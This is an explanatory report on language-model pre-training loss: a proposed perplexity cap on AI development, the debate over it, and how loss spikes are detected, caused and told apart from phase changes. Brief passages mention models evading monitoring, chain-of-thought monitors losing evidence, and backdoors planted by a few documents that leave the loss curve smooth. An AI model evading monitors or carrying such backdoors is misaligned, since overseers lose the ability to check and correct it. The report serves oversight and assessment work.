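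Engineers investigate a loss that is higher than expected because it costs them money. They have less reason to question a lower one, although it may matter more for safety. A developer plans its tests and safeguards around the abilities it expects, and a run whose loss is lower than forecast may produce a model more capable than the developer planned for. An unexplained improvement can also mean that the record of compute is wrong.

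The K2-Horizon flagship's loss jumped from 0.88 to 1.10 at the start of its second phase, meaning that the typical probability it gave the right token fell from about 41% to 33%. The new data mixture and the missing optimizer state could each have raised the loss, but in different ways.

The loss on a mixture of data is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so it can rise when the mixture changes even if the model does not. For example, if a model's loss is 0.6 on code and 2.0 on web text (invented figures), its loss is 0.88 on a mixture of the two with 20% web text and 1.10 on one with 36%, because the second mixture is harder to predict.

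If the optimizer state is missing when a new phase starts, Adam's running averages restart from zero, and the first updates may be badly scaled and push the model away from a good solution until the averages recover. The software calculates the first loss of the new phase before it changes any weights, so a jump in that value must come from the data or from a mistake in loading the checkpoint. A rise over the following steps would point to the optimizer.

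Single batches vary, so it is more reliable to run the last checkpoint of the first phase on a few hundred batches of the new mixture without training it. If the average loss is about 1.10, the change in data explains the jump. The assessor can then test an early checkpoint from the second phase on the old mixture. A loss still close to 0.88 would show that the model had not become worse at predicting the old data. Outsiders can do most of this because the K2 team released its pre-training data and kept milestone checkpoints.

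The jump was probably harmless. The team's finished flagship ranks first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four open models from around the same time. This is indirect evidence, since months of later training could have repaired some early damage, but a planned change of data is enough to explain the jump, and there is no sign of anything worse. The old forecast no longer applies to the rest of that run, because the new data mixture has its own irreducible loss and needs its own fit.

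### A proposal to limit AI development by loss

Until late 2026, loss curves mattered mostly to engineers. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they be used to govern the pace of AI development. He published the company's own measurements to support the idea, even though they help competitors.

Pachocki regards a language model as primarily a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, a computer can store that token in one bit, and more probable tokens take less space. A model with lower loss can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file. Pachocki argues that most of what developers do after pre-training makes use of intelligence that compression has already produced, which would make loss, or log-perplexity, the best single measure of progress.

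The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of held-out code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, so the typical probability they assign to the right token has risen from 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki's chart places abilities alongside these values, and Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, close to one bit per token, but says he does not know what they will be.

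He wants developers to agree on norms for testing such models before anyone uses them. He also proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which no developer would cross until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), helps explain the choice of milestone. He reports that better pre-training makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has less evidence. If he is right, pre-training loss tracks how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which is important to safety and which a benchmark score can miss.

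Several people who work on AI risk welcomed the proposal. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, calling perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that it is exactly the right metric but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. (Compute-based triggers are covered below, under the scheduling of evaluations.) Mowshowitz called on other developers to publish their figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's figures twelve days after Pachocki's post. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw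 three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

### Reading the fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's figures also show the loss falling much faster this year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.79 to 0.70 would take four years at the old rate and seven months at the new one.

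The exact ratio depends on how one fits the trend, as expected with so few points. METR's range is four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pre-training for two years. On this account, a model released around March 2026 then combined two years of accumulated research, and larger runs followed on computing capacity that was already available. gw does not insist on this explanation but thinks METR should have treated it as the default. Anthropic's curve lends it some support. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster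 in 2026, but less distinctly, partly because it was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

The chart plots loss against date, so it shows that OpenAI's models improved but not whether they beat expectations or OpenAI simply used more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Calculating the expected loss from a scaling law also requires knowing the training compute.

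General measures of ability show no matching break. Three METR researchers suggest, in a note that Techkoll summarises, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Lower loss and better use of output both raise benchmark scores. OpenAI's gains may have come mainly from reasoning while its loss was flat and more from pre-training since then, so total ability could have risen steadily. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, but if it is correct, loss measures only one of at least two things that make a model capable.

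### Progress that loss does not register

Pachocki concedes that his measure ignores advances made after pre-training. Kaplan's figures show how large those advances can be. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability scale Anthropic uses. The later o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

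Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from the chart. He sees little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by pre-training loss alone would have missed most of what changed in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the size of the omission. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula of this kind:

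$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The coefficient c, the improvement per year among models with equally good pre-training, was 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of their progress (52%, with a margin from 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued under a fixed limit on loss.

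This is less damning for a policy than it sounds, since halving the pace would be a considerable slowdown. But Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap led developers to put all their effort into whatever it didn't restrict. Kaplan expects a cap to have that effect, and he considers reinforcement learning the riskier route. He notes that Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and that there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Besides loss, he would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

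In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it is plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter systems within the limit. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better pre-training methods without using them, so progress could jump if a company later broke the limit or a rival stole the methods. They still support the proposal because they think delay is worth having and the rules could be extended later.

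### Comparing figures between developers

Loss per token depends on how text is split into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another's splits it into 320, and their models' average losses are 0.80 and 0.625 nats per token. The second model's loss appears far better than Pachocki's 0.68, and the first's far worse. But the total loss is 200 nats in both cases, so the two models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives 0.2 for each. In response to the objection, OpenAI staff said that such an adjustment is not hard, and Ivanov made one in his own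 analysis.

Tokenizers may affect OpenAI's own chart as well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, the loss per token goes up, which could make the improvement after GPT-4 look smaller than it was.

Choosing the text is harder than adjusting for tokens. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that newer models may simply have trained on more code. He suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data, and his main result hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring. But scores on individual datasets did not always agree so closely, and OpenAI admits that its held-out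 set is small. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared set.

### Choosing a limit and enforcing it

Even with a perfect dataset, someone has to decide which loss is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of AI, responded to the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki was also uncertain about the next range. A scaling law can predict that a run will end at a loss of 0.70, but not what a model at that loss can do. Some abilities may emerge abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, a possibility discussed later.

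Larsen and colleagues list two related difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: loss is detached from the evaluations people act on, and nobody knows its floor. The significance of a drop in loss depends on that floor. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.40, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes a quarter of the reducible loss, but if it is 0.60, the same step removes half.

A model with a lower loss can still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.6, and so always ranks it first. Its loss is 0.51. A second model gives the right token a probability of 0.95 nine times in ten and 0.1 the rest of the time. Its loss is only 0.28, although it is wrong on a tenth of the tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off and shows that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy rises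 enough to match. The paper also proves that a model can have very low perplexity on a sequence it predicts incorrectly. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee correctness, but this is consistent with Raschka's observation that loss still correlates remarkably well with how useful models seem in practice.

A limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. Kaplan thinks they could do this with almost no downside, and Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, agrees that it should be easy to raise perplexity with only trivial harm to useful abilities. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics would be easier to game. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite because it gives at least one correct token a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely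 capable.

Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about cases in which the intent is unclear than about a missing letter, which anyone would notice. For example, a developer might adopt an unusual tokenizer or train the model to predict several tokens at once. They want outside auditors to read the pre-training code and data, and possibly to train the model a little further to see whether its loss suddenly improves. A published loss figure would be of little use to the auditors without the run's full record.

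## Finding loss spikes and tracing their cause

A scaling law predicts the smooth fall of the loss over weeks of training, but most large runs also have occasional loss spikes, in which the loss suddenly rises above its recent level and usually comes back within a few steps. A spike may do no measurable harm or may ruin the model. Anyone who reads the log needs a rule for what counts as a spike and a way to find its cause.

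### Scoring a spike

Loss varies a little from batch to batch, so the size of a jump means something only in relation to that ordinary variation. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a 70-billion-weight model that preceded K2-Horizon, uses this score:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here y is the loss at step t and m is the median loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the losses in that window and their rolling median. Multiplying MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the variation follows a bell curve. The K2 team flags any step with a score above 5. *K2-Horizon* keeps this rule and also defines an episode as starting at the first flagged step and ending once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

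In one published case from the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss was 1.07 for a single step when the rolling median was 0.89, which gave a score of about 15. One unit of the score was therefore 0.18/15, or 0.012, so the detector's threshold of 5 corresponded to a loss of 0.95. If the noise were normally distributed, a score above 5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million steps. Real losses vary more widely than a normal distribution predicts, so a few scores just above 5 may be ordinary noise.

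The median matters because a spike distorts the mean and standard deviation. One measure in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) counts steps whose loss lies more than seven standard deviations from a trailing window of 1,000 steps. Suppose the loss sits at 0.9 and then jumps to 5.4 for ten steps. The window's standard deviation rises to about 0.45 and the threshold to about 4.1, so the rule would miss a jump to 3 until those ten steps leave the window. The median and the MAD would hardly change.

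### Monitors that act during the run

The monitor for the flagship's training run was cruder than the score. Every 30 minutes, it checked the last 35 minutes of losses for ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. Checkpoints were 250 steps apart, so a spike that began at step 199,540 would send the run back to step 199,500. A looser test looked for five consecutive steps above 0.95, with at least one above 0.99, and only notified engineers.

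Requiring the whole window to be high excludes isolated noisy steps, and requiring a peak excludes a loss that is slightly high but stable. The one-step spike to 1.07 would have met neither condition, and training continued unaffected. A monitor is used to decide whether to interrupt an expensive run, so it can ignore most of the spikes a detector should count.

Fixed thresholds work only while the loss stays in its usual range. After the flagship's change of data mixture, its average loss was between 1.10 and 0.98 for the rest of pre-training. With the settings above, the first condition would have held almost continuously, and one noisy step over 1.2 would have forced a restart. An assessor should therefore check when the developer last adjusted the thresholds. If they are too high for the current loss, the monitor can miss a serious spike, and the short restart log will make training look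 more stable than it was.

### How often spikes occur

*K2-Horizon* applies the same detector to every pre-training run in the family:

| Run | Steps | Spikes in accepted history | Spikes on erased branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B (sparse) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
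| Flagship, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| Flagship, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The rollback log is a better measure of how much trouble engineers had with a run than a count of spikes. In their accepted histories, the 7B model and the flagship's first phase had similar spike rates, 37 and 40 per 100,000 steps, but engineers rolled the flagship back 13.8 times per 100,000 steps and the 7B model only 3.9 times. The 3.7B model had more than twice as many spikes as the 32B model but needed only one rollback, while the 32B model needed thirteen. Of the flagship's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike, and an assessor would want to know the reason for the other five.

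Spike sizes vary widely. In the flagship's first phase, the median spike peaked at a score of about 17 and the largest at about 950.

When spikes occur seems to depend on the learning rate. In the K2-V2 run, where the rate fell along a cosine curve, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. So did 91% of those in the 0.9B run, which had a similar schedule. In the runs that stayed at their peak rate, the share was between 43% and 67%, and the K2 team suspects that the constant rate is why spikes continued. The flagship's mid-training fits this explanation, since it ran mostly at a lower rate and had only 12 spikes in 57,000 steps, ten of them barely over the threshold. But the data had also changed, so the low count can't be attributed to the learning rate alone.

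Some large runs have almost no spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) plots the loss of a sparse model at every pre-training step, and the curve has only one spike. The model's developers credit detailed monitoring of the optimizer and of the model's specialised sub-networks. They also say they did not smooth the curve. This is worth checking in any such plot, because a moving average over 100 steps would turn the flagship's one-step jump of 0.18 into a bump of 0.002.

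### Whether the gradient norm gives warning

Engineers often watch the gradient norm for early warning of loss spikes. The K2 team tested this by estimating the chance that a spike begins at a given step from the gradient norm over the preceding steps, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. Only the norm over the last ten steps clearly helped predict a spike. When it was one standard deviation higher (on a log scale), the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction.

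Even the signal in the last ten steps before a spike would make a poor alarm. Suppose one step in a thousand starts a spike. A norm two standard deviations above normal multiplies the odds by about 3.6, to less than four in a thousand, so an alarm set at that level would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. The team also notes that a rise so close to the start of a spike may already be part of it.

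*IntFold* (2025) reports a clearer warning in a different kind of model, one that predicts the structures of biological molecules. The gradient norm exploded before the model's repeated loss spikes, and the run could not converge. The developers traced the large gradients to abnormally large internal values that one part of the network was passing to another. These values appeared first in the later layers and spread to earlier ones as training went on. The developers skipped any sample whose values exceeded 40,000. Whenever the gradient norm passed a threshold, they also returned to a checkpoint and resumed with fresh batches. The gradient norm was useful there because a single component was failing progressively. It is less likely to help with spikes that start within a few steps.

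### What causes spikes

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for loss spikes. More than one can operate in the same run, and most affect some quantity that the developer could have logged.

#### Curvature above the stability limit

Suppose that along one direction the loss is a simple bowl, ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. The slope is λθ, so a plain gradient step with learning rate η moves the weight to

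$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

Each step brings the weight closer to the bottom as long as the curvature λ is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that limit, each step overshoots and lands further up the opposite side. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step leaves the weight at 90% of its previous distance from the bottom. At 21, each step leaves it at 110%, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as far from the bottom as when it started.

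Real networks often train with some of their curvature slightly above the limit. When Farid trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), several of the largest curvatures were 5% to 14% too high and the run did not diverge. Along the direction in which the weights moved, the curvature was right at the limit. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, therefore measure curvature along the gradient g:

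$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top H g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For Adam, H is first rescaled by the same factors that Adam applies to the gradient. In a small network trained with Adam, the largest curvature exceeded 2/η at ten points, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when λ_grad also exceeded 2/η.

The usual remedy is to lower the learning rate, which slows training. Few logs of frontier runs are likely to contain λ_grad, because Bai and colleagues found it demanding to compute for models much larger than 200 million weights.

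#### Adam's lagging second-moment estimate

Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of v, a running average of that weight's squared slopes:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The setting β₂ determines how slowly the average forgets. At 0.999 the most recent 700 or so steps supply half of it, and at 0.95 the most recent 14 do. Bai and colleagues describe how a slow average can produce a spike:

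1. Training goes well and the loss falls.
2. The slopes in some layers shrink, and v shrinks after them. Adam now divides by a smaller number, which raises the effective curvature.
3. The effective curvature passes 2/η and the slopes start to grow. But v still consists mostly of old, small values and keeps falling, so the steps get larger when they should get smaller. The loss shoots up.
4. The slopes become large enough to dominate the average. Then v rises and the steps shrink.
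5. The effective curvature drops below the limit and the loss recovers.

In the simplest experiment, a one-dimensional bowl-shaped loss with β₂ = 0.99, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845. Over those 63 steps, the effective step size grew by more than a third. When v averaged over far fewer steps, it tracked the slopes closely and the loss only oscillated.

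The gradient norm and the size of √v are worth logging separately for each layer. Bai and colleagues often saw gradients in certain layers become unusually small before a spike. A norm taken over the whole model can hide this, which may be one reason the flagship's gradient norm was so uninformative.

Lowering β₂ is the obvious remedy, and it reduced the number of spikes when Bai and colleagues trained a 187-million-weight language model on 100 billion tokens. It doesn't prevent every spike, since every K2-Horizon pre-training run used a β₂ of 0.95 and the family still had hundreds. Bai and colleagues have a proof only for the one-dimensional case, and they expect that in large models the shape of the loss and the behaviour of Adam act together.

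A planned change can have the same effect. *COPUS* (2026) attributes spikes in its runs to increases in batch size, because the learning rate rose with the batch size while v still reflected the earlier gradients. These spikes passed within a few steps. An assessor can identify them by comparing their dates with the configuration log. Batch size increases don't always cause spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a nearly spike-free run in which the batch size increased three times.

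#### Growing attention and output logits

A logit is a raw score that a network converts into a probability. Transformers calculate logits inside each attention layer, where they determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and at the output, where they determine the probability of each possible next token.

When attention logits grow very large, nearly all the attention weight falls on one token, and a small change in the network can switch it to another. Developers can track this growth by logging the largest attention logit in each layer. The standard remedy is QK-Norm, which rescales the query and key vectors whose dot product gives the logit. Chen and colleagues used it in all their runs to rule out this cause, and the IntFold developers had far fewer spikes after adding it together with extra normalisation layers.

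Adam can cause the average output logit to drift. The gradient of the loss with respect to each output logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus one for the correct token. These gradients add up to zero, so plain gradient descent cannot shift the average. Adam divides the updates for different tokens by different amounts, which depend strongly on how common each token is. The updates then no longer cancel, and the average can drift far from zero over a long training run.

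To catch this, a developer should log the mean and overall size of the output logits. Google introduced a remedy called z-loss, a small penalty on logits that stray from zero, when it trained the 540-billion-weight model PaLM. Developers can instead subtract the average after every step, or train the output layer with a simpler optimizer than Adam.

#### Low-precision arithmetic

The drift would do no harm in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But most developers train in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048.

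Chen and colleagues give the example of two options with logits 0 and 1, which have probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both logits drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. In bfloat16 both round to −1,024, so the difference between them is lost and the probabilities become 50% each.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on models of 28 million weights, each trained on 16 billion tokens. At the highest learning rate, all five runs with a bfloat16 output layer failed late in training, and none of the five with a 32-bit output layer did. In a related experiment with 404 million weights, two runs had nearly identical losses for most of training, and then the loss of the one with the higher learning rate rose and never recovered. Its output logits had been growing since long before the loss rose. They provoked these failures with unusually high learning rates and acknowledge that spikes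 in ordinary large runs may be different.

An assessor can detect the problem by measuring the difference between the logits the model computes and the same logits recomputed in 32-bit arithmetic from the same internal state. This can be done on any stored checkpoint, even if the developer didn't log the difference. Computing the output layer in 32 bits fixes the problem but takes a lot of compute. The remedies for logit drift worked as well in these experiments and took much less.

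#### Bad data

Faulty text is the most obvious explanation for a loss spike. The K2 team removes truncated documents and endless repetitions because one such defect spoils many tokens at once. To check whether faulty text caused a spike, an assessor needs the loss on each token in the batch where the spike occurred and the documents those tokens came from.

The tokens with the highest loss are often unremarkable. In one spike that Chen and colleagues examined, the model's worst prediction was for the end of the word "Commandery" in an ordinary sentence about a commemoration. The model put nearly all its probability on a different ending, and the loss on that token was 610 nats. When the researchers replaced the word fragment before it with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the final model worse. Skipping whole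 batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike.

The two pairs of K2-Horizon models that trained on identical batches also suggest that data is seldom the whole cause. In their accepted histories, the 3.7B model had more than seven times as many spikes as its 36B partner, and the 7B model had four times as many as its 32B partner. The team published the logs, so anyone can look for spikes that fall on the same steps in both models of a pair, which would point to bad data.

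*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes a way to handle loss spikes without assuming that the training text caused them. When the loss spikes, the software skips that update and returns the data to a later batch at random. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for the affected step.

### Replaying the spike

Logged statistics can suggest the cause of a spike, and engineers can test that cause by replaying part of the run. They reload a checkpoint from shortly before the spike and train again, changing one thing at a time.

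| Same checkpoint, same batches | Same checkpoint, different batches | Different checkpoint, same batches | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | Not needed | Not needed | A passing hardware fault, or rounding noise in a borderline state |
| Spike | No spike | Spike | The data |
| Spike | Spike | No spike | The state of the weights or optimizer |
| Spike | No spike | No spike | A vulnerable state and a batch that set it off |

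PaLM is the best-known example of the last row. *COPUS* recounts that PaLM's loss spiked roughly 20 times, and that the developers recovered by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batches around each spike. Chen and colleagues report that the spikes did not recur when the developers fed the same batches to the model from a different checkpoint. The spikes therefore came from the combination of particular batches and a particular model state, not from bad data alone, and skipping the batches avoided that combination.

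The flagship's repeated failures after restarts from step 199,500 are harder to classify. Five of the six attempts spiked, and each spike began between steps 199,538 and 199,542. Such consistent timing makes a random hardware fault very unlikely, and something in those batches probably triggered the spikes. Yet the replay from step 196,000 passed the same point without a spike, and so did four later restarts from step 199,500, presumably from the new checkpoint the replay had saved there.

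The team's fixed shuffling implies that the data order was the same. If so, the model got through the batches that had stopped it five times, and the only difference was 3,500 steps of retraining, in which rounding alone would have made the weights slightly different. The state saved in the old checkpoint was apparently already vulnerable, so restarting from it could not help. Spikes returned a few hundred steps later, so the new state was not fully stable either.

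The one attempt that did not spike shows why a single replay is not enough. If a spike recurs five times in six, there is a 17% chance that one replay won't spike, and a less than 0.5% chance that three in a row won't. Replaying from step 199,500 to step 199,540 takes about 1.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the flagship's pre-training. The harder part is having the right checkpoint, with its optimizer state, since a replay from a milestone saved 5,000 steps earlier may not reproduce the spike.

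An engineer can also rerun training from the same checkpoint on the same batches with one setting changed. If the spike disappears with a 32-bit output layer, numerical precision was involved. If it disappears with a lower learning rate, the engineer has learned little about the cause, because a lower rate suppresses most kinds of spike.

### A spike that never recovers

In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) trained their MIST models, which have up to 1.8 billion weights, on text descriptions of molecules. On larger datasets, the loss sometimes jumped to a higher level and stayed there. Training continued, but the model never converged, so anyone who missed the jump would have kept a useless run going.

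The team looked for the cause by varying one thing after another:

- Full 32-bit precision made no difference.
- The spikes occurred on three generations of GPU in several supercomputers, which ruled out a faulty machine.
- They occurred with different shufflings of the data and different tokenizers, and the team could not trace them to any particular example.
- Models with fewer than ten layers did not spike, and deeper ones seemed more prone to it.
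- Smaller batches brought the spikes forward, and stronger weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) delayed them.
- A much lower learning rate prevented them, but the final loss was worse.

Lowering β₂ and normalising the signal before each layer instead of after it together stabilised training. The benefit of a lower β₂ fits Bai and colleagues' account of a lagging average, although MIST used a relative of Adam called LAMB. On a loss curve, this failure could look much like the late failures that Chen and colleagues produced. Higher precision fixed those failures but had no effect on this one, so the shape of a spike is not enough to identify its cause.

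The damage was also visible in the weights. Immediately after the spike, the largest eigenvalues of the feed-forward layers' weight matrices became much more similar across layers, while those of the attention layers kept their usual spread. An assessor who has only a checkpoint from after the spike could look for this pattern.

### What a spike implies about safety

A narrow spike that recovers is weak evidence that something is wrong with the model. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained two models on biological sequences and text, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data. Wide spikes deserve more attention. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that they sometimes drive benchmark scores to nearly random levels, and the K2-V2 team rolled back wide spikes because it had seen some hurt performance on later tasks.

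Average loss and benchmark scores measure general ability. A model could recover both and still refuse fewer dangerous requests than before the spike, because such requests make up very little of any training or test set. We have no particular reason to expect this, but it is easy to check. Where a wide spike remains in the accepted history, the assessor should run the same safety tests on the nearest checkpoints before and after it. Spikes on erased branches don't need this check.

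How engineers responded to a spike may matter more than the spike itself. If they skipped batches, the model did not learn from some of the declared data. If they lowered the learning rate or changed β₂, the rest of the run no longer followed the original plan, and a forecast based on that plan may not apply. The record should include the cause they suspected and the evidence for it, although engineers often rely on judgement when deciding to roll back.

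A training run without spikes can also hide a safety problem. A few documents that plant a backdoor would barely move the average loss, and a model can learn to do something dangerous while the curve falls smoothly. Late in mid-training, the flagship's scores on a reasoning test and a programming test dropped briefly with no noticeable change in the loss, much as the 3.7B model's scores had. Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that some spikes mark a move to a different kind of solution. They sort the spikes they saw in transformers into neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic, and say that telling these apart reliably is still an open problem. A spike followed by a lasting change in behaviour may be a phase change, but confirming that takes more evidence than the loss curve.

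## Telling an instability from a change in what the model has learned

After most loss spikes, a model resumes its earlier learning, whereas a phase change lastingly alters how it computes something. Farid lists the two as separate behaviours of training. An assessor who sees a spike needs to check whether anything broke, while one who sees a phase change needs to consider that safety tests on earlier checkpoints may no longer describe the model.

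A spike detector won't find phase changes, because the loss falls when a model learns something new. The best-documented phase change in language models appears as a stretch of the loss curve steeper than the parts on either side.

### Induction heads

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which select the earlier tokens the model uses. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. This normally takes two heads in different layers. The one in the earlier layer marks each token with information about the token before it, so the induction head can find a token that came after "Mrs" and copy it.

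Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much extra context improved each model's predictions, they calculated how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training. This means the probability a model gave the correct token was typically at most 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50 before the rise, and about 49% higher after it.

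Induction heads formed during the same period of training as the bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot combine heads across layers, had no bump and never gained much from longer context.

Olsson and colleagues then tested whether the heads caused the improvement. They modified the architecture so that each head had access to a mixture of the current token and the one before it, which makes induction possible with a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use their context, and deeper models did so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the benefit of context. The evidence for large models is weaker because it includes no removal experiments, and some of these models were measured at only 15 points during training.

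*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the same kind of change in a small two-layer model that had to label an item from two labelled examples in its context. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in its context instead of among all five in the data, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats rather than 1.61. After a plateau, the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. The model had replaced one method with another, since cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output after the drop lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although those heads had helped earlier in training.

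### Grokking and hidden progress

Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but nearly all the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%.

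The researchers worked out the method the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the total. It does this at five frequencies at once, and the right answer is where the five waves reinforce each other. Once they knew the frequencies, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and calculate two further losses:

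- Restricted loss uses only the five frequencies. It falls as the network builds the general method.
- Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the error on the training examples. It rises as the network stops relying on memory.

These measures divided training into three periods. The network memorised the examples during the first 1,400 passes. It then built the general method until pass 9,400, but its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, so for about 8,000 passes neither curve showed what it was learning. The test loss fell only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network shed the memorised answers.

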